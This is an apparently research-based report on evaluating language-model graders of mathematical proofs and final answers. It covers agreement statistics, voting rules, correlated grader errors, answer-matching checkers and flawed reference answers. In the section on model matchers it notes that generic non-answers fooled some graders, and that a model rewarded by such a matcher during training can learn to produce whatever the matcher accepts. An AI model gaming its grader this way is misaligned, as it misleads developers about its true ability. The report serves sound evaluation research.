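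The grader's pass mark can differ from the experts'. In the invented example, keeping the expert's mark at 6 and raising the grader's to 7 increases kappa from 0.60 to 0.74. The higher mark corrects the grader's verdicts on proofs 4 and 5 but wrongly fails proof 2. A harsh grader needs a lower mark instead. If the medallists' mark is 6, lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's mark to 5 raises kappa from 0.57 to 0.85.

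A pass mark tuned in this way needs to be confirmed on fresh data. In the invented example, the whole improvement is one extra matching verdict. If we added an eleventh proof that the expert scored 7 and the grader scored 6, the original mark would become the better one, with a kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.56. Choosing the best of several marks partly selects for luck, so the kappa at the chosen mark tends to be too high. It is safer to choose the mark on one set of expert-scored proofs and measure agreement on another, preferably one that covers different problems, because graders often face the same borderline questions in proofs of the same problem.

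### Two grades, three grades and finer scales

Coarser grades usually raise agreement even when the grading stays the same. On the ten proofs, the grader matches the expert's exact score three times, the expert's ProofBench band (0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7) six times, and the expert's verdict nine times with a pass mark of 4. So higher agreement on a simpler scale does not by itself show that the scale improves the grading.

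This matters for the results for two and three grades in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 101 research tasks and 2,593 human-written criteria. Nine annotators with technical backgrounds judged 303 reports by commercial research agents, deciding whether each criterion was satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same reports. The graders' macro F1 with the annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

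The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. But merging two grades removes every disagreement between them, so some improvement was to be expected. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer grades. If all grades are equally common, its macro F1 is about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the graders' average would be about 0.46 with two grades and 0.32 with three. By this rough calculation, the graders still do worse with the middle grade included, but the gap is smaller than in the original figures. Merging the grades also lowered each agent's score by six to eight percentage points without changing their order.

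In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark students' short answers to science questions under separate marking schemes, rather than merging grades afterwards. The model was given a reference answer and the guidelines for each scheme. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Kappa corrects for chance, so fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop. However, the five labels are different kinds of answer, such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", rather than steps from bad to good, so the result is little help in deciding whether a proof grader should use five scores or eight.

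*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares scores given by twelve graduate students and six models to 150 items, using scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. None of the benchmarks tests technical reasoning. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' and the models' average scores.

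| Scale | All 12 people | Six men | Six women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

The 0-to-5 scale had the highest agreement overall, but its lead over the 0-to-100 scale was small. The best scale varied between benchmarks, with 0 to 100 doing best on sentence similarity and 0 to 10 on chatbot replies. Li and colleagues give this variation as a reason to check agreement task by task. The 0-to-10 scale's poor overall result depends heavily on the human raters. The models' scores are the same in all three columns, but their agreement with the men fell much further on that scale than their agreement with the women. The men also agreed less with one another on it.

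The experiment shows that a grader's scores on one range may not convert neatly to another. On chatbot replies, the correlation between a model's own scores on the three ranges averaged 0.74, compared with 0.96 on moral choices. Some of that inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers used a setting that makes models' outputs vary. The experiment also doesn't compare coarse grades with fine ones, because raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10.

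### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

The case for keeping more than two grades comes from Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*. Cole treats a pass-or-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Let s be the hidden score and t the cutoff. Every score can then move closer to the cutoff or further from it without any verdict changing:

s′ = t + d(s − t)

Here d is any positive number. With a cutoff of 5.5 and d = 0.5, hidden scores of 1.5, 4.5 and 6.5 become 3.5, 5 and 6. The verdicts are fail, fail and pass both before and after, so a developer who trains a model on them would see no difference, although the worst proof has improved and the best has got worse. Adding a third, lowest grade for scores below 2.5 would reveal the change, because the first proof would rise from that grade to the middle one. Cole proves that when scores follow a normal distribution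 before and after the change, two fixed cutoffs are enough to detect any stretch of this kind.

To test this, Cole had Qwen3.5-27B grade answers to mathematics and science questions on seven criteria, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. Cole fitted a statistical model to the grades and stretched the hidden scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, making 14 cases across the two subjects. In all 14, the three-grade results changed but the pass-or-fail results stayed exactly the same. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. Cole gave the test the distribution of grades before and after the change, which a developer would have to estimate.

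The changes were artificial, and nobody compared the grades with human marks. More grades also can't reveal every problem. If a model learns a style that raises its score on every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would, its grades will look like those of a better model on any scale. In one constructed case, two models had identical grades although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, and only an outside check, such as expert marks, could tell them apart.

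Cole's recommendation is compatible with the results from *ResearchRubrics*, because a grader can record fine-grained scores and researchers can apply a pass mark to them later. They can't recover a partial score from a verdict of "fail". Fine-grained scores are especially useful for choosing between answers. In the ProofBench best-of-16 test, a pass-or-fail grader selected much weaker proofs than graders that used the whole scale.

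### Low-cost graders on a thousand proofs

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested a pass mark and rules for combining verdicts on the 1,000 expert-scored olympiad proofs of IMO-GradingBench. Each grader received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, but no marking scheme for the problem, and could give 0, 1, 6 or 7. Both the graders' and the experts' scores counted as a pass at 6 or above.

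The low-cost graders were GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, all with downloadable weights. Grayzel chose them using 200 of the proofs, then compared them with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on another 200.

| Grader | Same verdict as experts | Kappa | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three low-cost graders | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
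| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0.00 | $0.00 |

Failing every proof would match the experts' verdict 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B improved on that by 16 percentage points and Claude by 14.

The difference between those two graders has a 90% interval from −2 to +6 percentage points. Grayzel set the largest acceptable loss of agreement at 5 points. By that standard, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek and the majority vote were no worse than either expensive model, while Gemma was clearly worse. The expensive models were better at ordering the proofs, with rank correlations with the experts' scores of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the individual low-cost graders. The evidence for replacing an expensive grader with a low-cost one is stronger for pass-or-fail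 verdicts than for partial credit.

Without a reference solution, small models did worse than expensive ones in the tests by Naik and colleagues, mainly because they passed more flawed proofs. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution closed this gap by sparing the grader some of the work. Both studies used GPT-OSS-120B, so newer small models can't be the whole explanation. But the studies also used different prompts and definitions of a pass, and neither graded the same proofs with and without a reference.

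### Majority and unanimity

Grayzel next ran the low-cost graders on all 1,000 proofs, including the 341 that experts had passed. A proof passes under the majority rule if at least two of the three graders pass it, and under unanimity only if all three do.

| Rule | Same verdict as experts | Precision | Recall | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 87.3% | 0.815 | 0.812 | 63 | 64 |
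| GPT-OSS alone | 84.2% | 0.716 | 0.889 | 120 | 38 |
| Gemma alone | 80.1% | 0.640 | 0.953 | 183 | 16 |
| Majority | 86.3% | 0.744 | 0.912 | 107 | 30 |
| Unanimity | 87.9% | 0.855 | 0.777 | 45 | 76 |

A unanimous rule is always at least as strict as a majority rule, since every unanimous pass is also a majority pass. In this experiment, it passed 62 fewer bad proofs than the majority rule but rejected 46 more good ones. The majority rule is therefore better for this set only if failing a good proof does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as passing a bad one.

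The share of passes that are correct also depends on the proportion of good proofs in the set. If experts would pass only 5% of a harder set, and the graders' error rates on good and bad proofs stayed the same, about 37% of unanimous passes would be correct, compared with 23% of majority passes.

Grayzel noticed the advantages of unanimity while analysing the results, so the rule, like a tuned pass mark, had to be tested on new data. Before grading 600 proofs that had played no part in the exploration, Grayzel recorded a prediction that unanimity would agree with the experts more often than the other combined rules. Instead, unanimity tied with majority at 87.3% agreement, and DeepSeek alone did slightly better at 87.8%. Unanimity again had higher precision than majority (0.861 against 0.776) but lower recall (0.783 against 0.923).

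The trade-off also held on ProofBench, but unanimity did worse overall there, with a kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.75 for majority. DeepSeek, the harshest of the three graders, passed only 61% of the good proofs, and a unanimous rule fails any proof that one grader fails. Gemma, the worst single grader on the first benchmark, was the best on ProofBench, and DeepSeek fell from best to worst. A grader or rule chosen on the first benchmark could easily have been the wrong one for the second.

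Results also changed between runs on the same proofs. Grayzel ran the low-cost graders four times on the 200 proofs in the first comparison. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, and the comparison with Claude used its best run. DeepSeek's agreement ranged from 86.0% to 90.5%. These ranges are wider than most of the differences between the leading graders. Some of the variation may arise because successive requests could go to different outside hosting companies. Grayzel ran the expensive models only once, so their variation is unknown. GPT-OSS-120B still met the standard against Claude when Grayzel used its four-run average.

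Requiring a unanimous verdict gave steadier agreement, from 89.5% to 91.5%. Repeated runs of a single model can provide much of this benefit. Running GPT-OSS-120B three times and requiring three passes gave 88.8% agreement, compared with an average of 85.1% for a single run. In ProofBench, where graders gave scores instead of verdicts, taking the median of five runs produced a smaller gain.

The scale caused some of the errors that remained when a pass required all three graders to agree. Experts had given a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 bad proofs that all three graders passed. The graders couldn't give those scores, so they had to choose between 1, which was far too low, and 6, which was a pass. Letting them use every score from 0 to 7 might prevent many of these errors without changing the models or the unanimity rule, though Grayzel did not test this.

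### When one objection is enough

There is a good argument for failing a proof when even one reading finds an error. Suppose a grader detects a certain hidden gap in 30% of independent readings. Over five readings, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of detecting the gap at least once. It has only a 16% chance of detecting it in a majority of them, so majority voting does worse than a single reading. This rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each reading wrongly finds an error in a correct proof 5% of the time, failing the proof on any one of five readings will reject it 23% of the time.

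Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested this rule on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench with a pass mark of 7. Taking the majority verdict from repeated readings hardly changed the results, however many readings there were. Failing a proof after any objection improved them steadily. The best version checked the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs passed from 92% to 86%.

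Some of those proofs may have deserved to fail. The researchers examined 20 proofs that the experts gave full marks but GPT-5 failed. They judged that GPT-5 had found a serious error in nine, a minor error in another nine, and no real error in two. For the small model Qwen3-30B, they judged 18 of 20 objections groundless. The rule therefore seems much safer with a strong grader. However, the researchers were reviewing their own method, and Grayzel's check with a stronger model was less favourable to the graders. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier scores, it agreed with the low-cost graders on 18 and with the experts on 22.

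Majority voting also helped only slightly in research at the National University of Singapore, where graders approved too many wrong answers. AICET's summary of the research, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, reports that models accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. The researchers therefore proposed letting a minority of graders veto an answer. Using human marks to correct the graders' results can help more than changing the voting rule. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test on feedback about 366 high-school Python programs, in which a statistical correction fitted to human labels had a maximum error of 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

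Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study graders that screen AI-written proofs before experts read them. They limit the share of valid proofs that a grader may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. Changing the number of objections needed to reject a proof only trades one error, rejecting valid proofs, for the other, accepting invalid ones. Taking more votes helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

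Splitting the grader's work into two tasks worked better than voting. The grader first looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in successively smaller parts. It then checks each possible error several times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof, and rejects the proof if it confirms at least one. With GPT-OSS-120B and a 5% limit on rejecting valid proofs, this method rejected 70% of the invalid proofs in a set based on the Putnam contest, compared with 38% for voting. On a research-level set, the figures were 58% and 36%.

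If one proof in ten is valid, those Putnam figures mean that an expert would read about 3.8 proofs for every valid one found, compared with 6.8 with voting. This assumes that the graders' settings stay within the 5% limit on new proofs. Nie and colleagues do not address this problem in their main results, though they suggest estimating the threshold from a small sample beforehand.

### Why ten graders are worth fewer than ten

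All these rules work best when graders make different mistakes. Grayzel's counts make it possible to check this on proofs. On their own, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Gemma passed 63, 120 and 183 of the 659 bad proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would pass the same bad proof only about three times:

659 × (63/659) × (120/659) × (183/659) ≈ 3.2

The other two graders caught only 18 of the 63 bad proofs that DeepSeek passed and missed the other 45. Some of this overlap comes from borderline proofs that had to be scored 1 or 6 on the scale, and in some cases the experts may have been wrong. But adding two graders removed far fewer errors than their separate error rates would suggest.

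An example from Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* explains why. Eight of ten graders say that a document is relevant to a question, which seems convincing. But if those eight share training data, a prompt or a blind spot, they may be repeating one mistake. A common way to measure this is the effective number of graders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten graders count as ten independent graders if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. As more graders join, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with an average error correlation of 0.4 never counts as more than 2.5 independent graders.

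Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the effective number of models was also about 2.0 on a test with clearer right answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

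Choosing models from different companies may not prevent correlated errors. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, error correlations were higher within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34), but 21 grader configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent graders. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number is low.

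More accurate graders can also share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one set of paired answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much separate information as about 1.4 independent graders. A mixture of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, yet its majority vote was right less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% compared with 93.3%). A few accurate graders can therefore be better than a larger, weaker panel that provides more separate information.

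Repeated runs of one model can reduce random variation, but they also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each science answer. Even when all ten runs gave the same label, 19% of the two-way labels and 36% of the five-way labels differed from the reference labels.

Shared errors also affect significance tests. Ten graders marking 100 answers produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on one answer are not independent. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between two sets of answers, the difference was significant when the votes were treated as independent but not when each item counted once. On mathematics items, this happened in at most 2% of comparisons.

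Some methods try to allow for shared errors when they combine the votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give each grader a term for its own voting tendency and each pair a term for how often they vote together beyond that. For graders j and k with votes J of 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

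exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The h terms describe single graders and the W terms describe pairs, with each pair counted once. If the correlations between graders are the same on good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for those correlations. If the correlations differ, the pattern of agreement also helps show whether an answer is good. In an extreme case, each grader alone does no better than a coin toss, but the graders vote together on good answers and independently on bad ones. An ordinary vote would then give no information about an answer's quality, while a method that tracks agreement could become almost perfectly accurate as more graders were added.

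The method estimates all these terms from the votes, without human labels. With ten graders, it judged relevance with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a weighted vote and 80.4% for a simple majority. It also did better on toxicity and summaries. Kohli's results with other methods were much less encouraging. Two established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent graders would achieve. A third, which used the error correlations directly, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

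None of these methods for handling correlated votes has a published test on proofs or derivations, so a research team would need some expert-marked answers to choose between them. Hossain and colleagues did this for eight sets of factual claims. They used 100 human-labelled examples from each set to choose among four voting rules, and the choice was a simple majority every time.

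## Experiments on rules for matching final answers

A final answer is much easier to grade than a proof, because the grader only has to decide whether it means the same as the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human markers on 791 of 800 answers to olympiad problems. Simpler rules do worse, mainly because they reject correct answers written in unexpected forms. No matching rule can correct for a wrong reference answer, and these occur surprisingly often in some benchmarks.

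### From a full solution to a verdict

A checker extracts the final answer from the solution, normalises it (for example, by removing spaces and dollar signs), and compares it with the reference answer. Each step can go wrong. For example, a checker that takes the last number in a solution will extract 4 instead of 36 from "this gives 36 arrangements, as in step 4". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

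The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical sequence. The checker takes the answer that follows the model's reasoning and parses it with Math-Verify, a software library for comparing mathematical expressions. It accepts the answer if the resulting text is identical to the reference answer. Otherwise, it uses the library to test whether the two are mathematically equivalent. The Skywork team also had to put the reference answer in the same kind of box that models put around their final answers, because parsing it without one could change the expression.

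There are four main rules for the comparison itself:

- **Exact text** accepts an answer only if its characters match those of the reference.
- **Numerical tolerance** reads one number from each and accepts a small difference, such as 1% of the reference.
- **Symbolic equivalence** uses algebra software to check whether two expressions or sets are equal.
- **A model matcher** is a language model that decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

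The table shows the results of applying simple versions of these rules to five answers. The numerical rule ignores units. The model matcher is told to accept equivalent forms but reject answers with missing or extra solutions, using instructions similar to those in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026).

| Reference answer | Answer given | Exact text | Within 1% | Symbolic | Model matcher |
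|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n(n + 1)/2 | n²/2 + n/2 | Reject | No number to compare | Accept | Accept |
| (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) | all real numbers except −4 | Reject | No single number to compare | Reject: cannot read the words | Accept |
| 0.0495 | 0.05 | Reject | Reject: off by 1.01% | Reject | Depends on the rounding allowed |
| 3 hours | 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject if it keeps the unit | Accept if the question asks for hours |
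| x = 3 | x = 3 or x = −2 | Reject | Accept if it reads only the first number | Reject | Reject |

The third answer shows how arbitrary a tolerance limit can be. If the reference were 0.05 and the answer were 0.0495, the same gap would be exactly 1% and the answer would pass. The fourth shows a risk of ignoring units, because the same rule would also accept "3 minutes". The last answer could come from solving √(x + 6) = x by squaring both sides, which gives the roots 3 and −2. Only 3 satisfies the original equation, so accepting the answer would reward a real mistake.

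A tolerance that suits measurements can also be too loose for whole numbers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, even though being off by one would be a serious error in a counting problem. An audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found a similar problem, though the checker made only nine mistakes in 1,200 cases. In two of its three false acceptances, someone had changed a value in a circuit calculation by one unit, which was still within the tolerance. All six false rejections involved the same surface divided into a different mesh.

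### Human marks on 800 olympiad answers

Luong and colleagues tested their short-answer grader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solutions by that model and o3.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 517 | 8 |
| Humans reject | 1 | 274 |

The grader rejected 1.5% of the correct answers and accepted 0.4% of the wrong ones, giving a kappa of 0.98. When the same model sorted olympiad proofs into four categories without a reference solution, it chose the right category only 44.3% of the time.

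Most of the difference comes from the task. Matching a final answer doesn't require judging gaps in reasoning or partial credit, because the reference answer contains nearly all the information needed. Only two verdicts are possible, and people making the same comparison have little room to disagree.

The choice of problems also contributed to the high agreement. Luong and colleagues picked problems with short answers and reworded some others to have them. For example, a geometry problem that originally asked for a proof that an angle is 45° now asks for a third of the angle in degrees. A matcher can check the answer, 15, without assessing any geometry. The high agreement therefore applies to questions designed to have one clear answer, which many research questions don't have.

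### Rules that reject too much

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems in four mathematics datasets. It used GPT-4o's labels as the reference, and these had a kappa of 0.93 with human judgements on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers.

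A benchmark score can depend heavily on how the answer checker is configured. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tested four checker configurations on pairs of mathematically equivalent answers, so every rejection was a mistake. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the pairs, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on the inputs it was supposed to handle.

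Replacing rules with a model does not always help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers were actually correct, the rules would give the right verdict on 92% of answers and the model on 80%. The model's estimate of the share of correct answers would still be slightly closer to the true figure (74%, compared with 72% for the rules), but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out.

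That model did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on olympiad answers. The two tests used different models, prompts and problems, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Still, the gap is a good reason to test a particular matcher before trusting it, rather than relying on results for model matchers in general.

### Using a reference answer with a newer model

The best evidence that matching has become reliable comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They first compared several grading methods on one model's answers to hard MATH problems. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

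| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the question | 0.26 |

A very small model that was given the reference answer graded much better than a model about 400 times its size that was not. Without a reference, a grader has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Multiple choice makes matching trivial but changes the task, because a model can eliminate wrong options or spot the odd one out. A small model trained to pick the correct option without seeing the question was right 41% of the time on a benchmark with ten options per question.

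The MATH comparison used Math-Verify as its standard, so those figures show that a model can reproduce a rule-based checker's verdicts but can't show whether it grades more accurately. The researchers therefore also had people mark free-form answers to questions from two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent large models agreed with a human marker about as closely as the two markers agreed with each other, and even a model with 4 billion parameters came close. When strong models graded without a reference answer, over 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers that they accepted.

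These results cover only questions that both markers considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions, many of which had relied on their answer options to show what kind of answer was expected. Matching is also the wrong approach for some tasks. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, checking the answer for a loop is easier than comparing it with a sample network.

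Chandak and colleagues argue that matching became a good alternative only recently, because earlier models did it poorly. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduces a model trained for matching that was more accurate than larger general models. Rules have become less suitable as the models being tested improve. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

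Many developers now check each answer with rules first, then have a model review only the rejections. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, this reduced false rejections by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Because the model reviews only rejections, it can't catch a wrong answer that the rules accepted. Its instructions also need to be precise. The SageMath prompt allows for differences in notation or a "harmless neutral factor", and a lenient model might treat a missing factor of 2 as harmless.

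An answer can trick a model matcher into accepting it, a weakness that rules mostly avoid. Gupta and Joshi report tests with responses that contained only a symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Genuine answers seldom look like this, so the problem hardly affects ordinary benchmarks. It matters more when a developer uses the matcher to reward a model during training, because the model can learn to produce whatever the matcher accepts.

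### What physicists found in rejected answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audits physics benchmarks and shows how much the checking method can matter. Physicists examined questions on which the original grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They first decided whether the question and its reference answer were sound. If so, they then decided whether the model or the checker had made the mistake.

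| Benchmark | Original checker | Flawed question or reference | Checker wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a model | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Model | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On sound questions, the two rule-based checkers were wrong in 88 of the 91 cases, and the two that used a model were wrong in 7 of 16. In one PHYBench problem, the tension in a rope is √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the checker gave no credit because it compared their structure.

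The audit left out every question on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed at least once, so these figures are shares of rejected answers, not error rates, and they don't measure false acceptances. But they do show that rejection by a rule-based checker can be very weak evidence that a strong model made a mistake.

### When the answer key is wrong

Across the audit's six benchmarks, the physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to flawed questions or reference answers, 95 to checkers and 19 to the model. No matching rule can fix flawed questions or reference answers. One question, for example, required the lowest energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use for the particles' spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a checker that correctly follows its answer key will reject an answer that uses the other convention.

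Correcting errors in a benchmark can change scores substantially. In CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 problems on the theory of materials, experts repaired 29 questions or reference answers and dropped one problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same model matching answers before and after the repairs.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on 70 challenges from CritPt, another set of advanced physics problems. The physicists derived their own reference answers for 56 of these, and the model scored 82.6% on those 56 before they changed any questions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored about 66% on all 70. The official answers are not public, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from errors in those answers and how much from the original checker.

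*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found subtle errors in specialists' solutions to new problems they had written in their own fields. The benchmark has 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong, but the researchers found the errors in the experts' solutions when they took these cases back to them. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

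The researchers rewrote questions that asked for a formula to ask for numbers instead, because a model matcher would have added another source of error. One problem asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. The new version specifies the material's properties and the axions' speed, and asks for the rate at two different masses. Equivalent formulas then produce the same number. For example, if a question set P to 10, √6P/18 and P/(3√6) would both give about 1.36. The researchers also supplied values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list would not reveal which ones the formula needs.

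This method still depends on complete questions. After the final runs, the researchers found two prompts that had not fully specified their conventions. They changed the answer key to accept the choices that the tested models had made, but a new model could make another reasonable choice and be marked wrong. The only problem that Astra failed asked for an equation that would reproduce a given curve, and it could not easily be changed to have a numerical answer.

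Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, and a model's answers to those 5 never match it. If the model is right half the time, the checker will reject about 52 answers, of which only 2 or 3 are correct. If the model is right 98% of the time, the checker will reject about 7 answers, of which about 5 are correct. An expert could review those 7 quickly, and doing so could raise the model's measured score from about 93% to about 98%.

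However, reviewing only the rejected answers can raise a model's score but never lower it, because nobody rechecks an answer that matches a wrong key. A model is very unlikely to match a long decimal by chance, but it could make the same mistake as the expert. *TheoPhysEval*'s experts sometimes used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes somewhat more plausible. Checking a random sample of accepted answers as well would help to find these mistakes.

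### Right answers with faulty reasoning

An answer can match even when the reasoning behind it is unsound, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Physicists and AI models separately looked for the first false step in the solutions, and the lead author settled their disagreements.

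Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. But most of the errors did not affect the argument for the answer:

| Kind of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or repaired later | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a calculation, but too small to change the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 |

Only 2 of the 154 correct answers, or about 1%, were based on a bad argument. One was an answer to a question about whether attaching a mute to a violin raises or lowers a certain frequency. The model correctly said that the mute lowers it, but its reason was about the loudness of the vibration instead of its frequency.

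The 1% figure is probably too low for other kinds of work. Yeadon and colleagues chose questions whose answers are hard to guess, and they did not count a missing proof as an error if the claim was plausible. By that standard, the solution from Luong and colleagues that found g(x) = 5x without ruling out other functions could count as error-free. The 16% figure is also uncertain. In the cases that both reviews covered, they agreed only 79% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, and the author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

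A second measurement gives a higher rate but is weaker evidence. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a GPT model audited 105 chains of reasoning that an automatic method had certified on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The model rejected 34 chains, and 25 of those had answers that matched the key. Twenty of the 34 rejections were for gaps rather than errors, and the physics study would often not have counted such gaps. No person checked the audit, and the chains omitted some intermediate information that the auditor might have needed.

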